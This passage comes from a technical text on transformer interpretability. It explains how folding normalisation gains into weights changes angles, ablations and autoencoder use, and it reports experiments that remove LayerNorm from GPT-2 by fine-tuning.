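| GatedNorm or Dynamic Tanh | Directly on the stream | No | Permutations and sign flips | Keep the stream's axes |
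| AdaLN scales | Just before readers | Only for one condition at a time | Mixing only where scales keep a fixed ratio across conditions | Fold separately for each condition |
| Router | Expert scores | No | Reordering of experts | Study experts; fold earlier gains into the router too |

### Weights and angles change

Take two reading vectors, u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), with the gain γ = (2, 0.5) in front of them. They are orthogonal, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Folding turns them into

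u′ = (2, 0.5) and v′ = (2, −0.5).

Their dot product is now 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. Both vectors have grown in length from 1.41 to 2.06, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3.75/4.25 = 0.88, an angle of 28 degrees. Both neurons respond mainly to the first coordinate of the normalised stream, and if that stream varied equally in all directions, their inputs would have a correlation of 0.88. An analyst who compared only the stored weights would conclude that the two neurons detect unrelated things.

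The folded angle is better to report because the function does not determine the original one. Before folding, an analyst could double γ₁ and halve the first column of every reader without changing the function. After folding, only changes of basis that preserve angles are compatible with the division. In a LayerNorm model, the angle is fixed only after the analyst also subtracts the mean of each reader's weights, because adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to a reader does not change the function.

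Folding γ into a reader's weight matrix W changes WWᵀ, which contains the squared lengths of the rows and their dot products, to W diag(γ)²Wᵀ. A later rotation does not change this new matrix, because WQᵀ(WQᵀ)ᵀ = WWᵀ for any matrix W and rotation Q. Li and colleagues use the same identity to show that fine-tuning a matrix only by exact rotations of its input preserves the neurons' lengths, the angles between them and the matrix's singular values.

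### Recorded activations and ablations change

Folding a normalisation's gain and bias changes only one recorded activation, the normalisation's output, which goes from γ ⊙ Norm(x) + β to Norm(x). The queries, keys, neuron activations and residual stream stay the same. The other steps change more activations. Moving the value biases shifts each head's output by a constant, and removing the mean from everything written to the residual stream changes the stream.

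An ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average, to see how much the model depends on it. Suppose a normalised coordinate is 1, with scale γ = 2 and bias β = 3. Setting the normalisation's output to zero removes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 from the input to the layers that read it. In the folded model, the same ablation removes only 2, because the 3 is now part of those layers' biases. Replacing the coordinate with its average has the same effect in both models, because β contributes equally to the activation and its average, and so cancels.

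Removing the means from the stream changes which coordinates appear to matter. The vector (1, 5, 3) becomes (−2, 2, 0), so setting the third coordinate to zero has no effect. In the original model, the same ablation gives (1, 5, 0), which LayerNorm turns into a multiple of (−1, 3, −2) instead of (−2, 2, 0). After a rotation, coordinate 3 is a mixture of all the original coordinates, so ablating it is not equivalent to ablating the original coordinate 3.

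### Sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning need conversion

A sparse autoencoder trained on the unfolded output of a normalisation can still work after folding. Its encoder reads the activation, so γ and β can be folded into it, and its features fire exactly as before. The analyst converts its reconstruction a to match the folded activation by computing (a − β)/γ entry by entry. This fails where a gain is zero and magnifies errors where a gain is small. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 0.004 at an outlier coordinate, which would magnify the error there 250-fold. An autoencoder trained from scratch on the folded activation would probably learn different features, because its training would penalise errors at that coordinate far more.

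An autoencoder trained on the original stream of a LayerNorm model is harder to convert, because its encoder may have used the stream's mean, which the processed model no longer contains. Running the autoencoder on the original model is simpler.

Fine-tuning proceeds differently after folding, because the optimiser no longer updates gains and weights separately and weight decay shrinks the folded weights. Existing fine-tuning updates also have to be converted. If LoRA added BA to a reader, the equivalent update to the folded reader is BA diag(γ).

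### Freezing the division for one input

The division has no equivalent matrix, because doubling its input leaves its output the same. It can also do computation, as in the toy classifier studied in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, which relies on LayerNorm as its nonlinearity. Researchers therefore often run the model on one input, save the divisor at each normalisation and keep it fixed while they analyse that run. The path from the stream to the scores is then linear, so each layer's contribution to a token's score is its output divided by the saved number and multiplied by the unembedding. This method, called direct logit attribution, requires the final gain to be folded into the unembedding. The documentation of *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* warns that the directions for tokens are otherwise misleading.

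Freezing the divisor leaves out a component's effect on it. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4), and a token's score is the second coordinate after normalisation. The stream is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the score is 4/3.54 = 1.13. With the divisor frozen, the first component contributes nothing to the score. But removing that component leaves a shorter stream, (0, 4), whose root mean square is 2.83, so the score rises by 0.28 to 1.41.

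Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the frozen contribution to the correct token's score with the change in that score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the true effect, so freezing is a poor way to predict what removing a head's direct contribution would do. Freezing does have an advantage for dividing up a score, because the frozen contributions add up to the total (0 + 1.13 in the example), while the effects of removal add up to only 0.85.

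### Fine-tuning the division away

Baroni and colleagues also removed the division permanently from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number σ̄, its average over many tokens:

γ ⊙ (x − mean(x))/σ̄ + β.

Everything in this formula can be folded into the weights. Making the replacement everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. They began with the feed-forward layers, followed by the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the normalisation before the unembedding. The whole process took 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

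Earlier work from 2024 did this only for GPT-2 Small. It at first used a separate divisor for the first token, whose vector is unusually long. For the larger models, Baroni and colleagues penalized differences between tokens in the stream's standard deviation. An early version without this penalty worked only on the smallest model.

Kanavalau and colleagues' TaperNorm fades out the division gradually. They applied a LayerNorm version of it to the same models, changing all the chosen normalisations together instead of one by one. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, and the second column is for models fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm intact.

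| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Performance drops only slightly in every case, and neither method is consistently better. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a slight but lasting benefit.

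Unusual text is riskier. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was only slightly higher than the original's, so the high average came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. Without sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, the loss was 2.40. The fully tapered XL model of Kanavalau and colleagues reached 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. They did not test models with the large outliers of current language models, where a fixed divisor might work poorly.

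### What the models without LayerNorm show

In GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, the difference between frozen attribution and the effect of removing a head fell from 49% to zero, because the two are equal when the path to the scores is linear.

Removing LayerNorm did not bring a second expected benefit, more accurate attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The estimates are much faster but less accurate, and researchers had blamed LayerNorm for part of the error. On 480 prompts that require the model to choose the right name, Baroni and colleagues found the estimates no more accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinearities, such as attention, probably cause that part of the error.

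Comparing the models also confirmed how "confidence neurons" work. These neurons in the last feed-forward layer have large output weights but affect all the scores about equally, so they should matter mainly by changing the divisor, like the first component in the example above. Replacing any of the three strongest with its average raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

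In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it also changed, staying between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on this token fell only from 55% to 45%, so the vector's length explains at most part of that attention.

Such findings apply to the fine-tuned models, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using those models as stand-ins for the originals. Removing every division also limits geometric analysis, because angles between reading vectors then no longer have a meaning in terms of the function the model computes.

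### When to keep the original axes

Outlier dimensions exist only in the axes that training produced, so anyone studying their origin or effects has to work with the unrotated stream. It also helps to keep track of the gains, because an outlier that a tiny gain suppressed before folding looks large in the folded activation. An analyst who records only that activation, and doesn't check the small column in the folded reader, could easily overestimate how much the layers read from the outlier.

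Quantisation also depends on the axes, because rounding is not rotation-invariant. Two rotated copies of a model compute the same function in exact arithmetic but different functions when rounded to four bits. To explain a quantised model's behaviour, an analyst should study it with the weights, scales and axes it runs with.

In hidden layers that follow an activation function or a gate, the neurons are the natural starting point for analysis, and rotating them discards information that the function provides. Learned directions can still be useful there, but an analyst should describe them as combinations of neurons.
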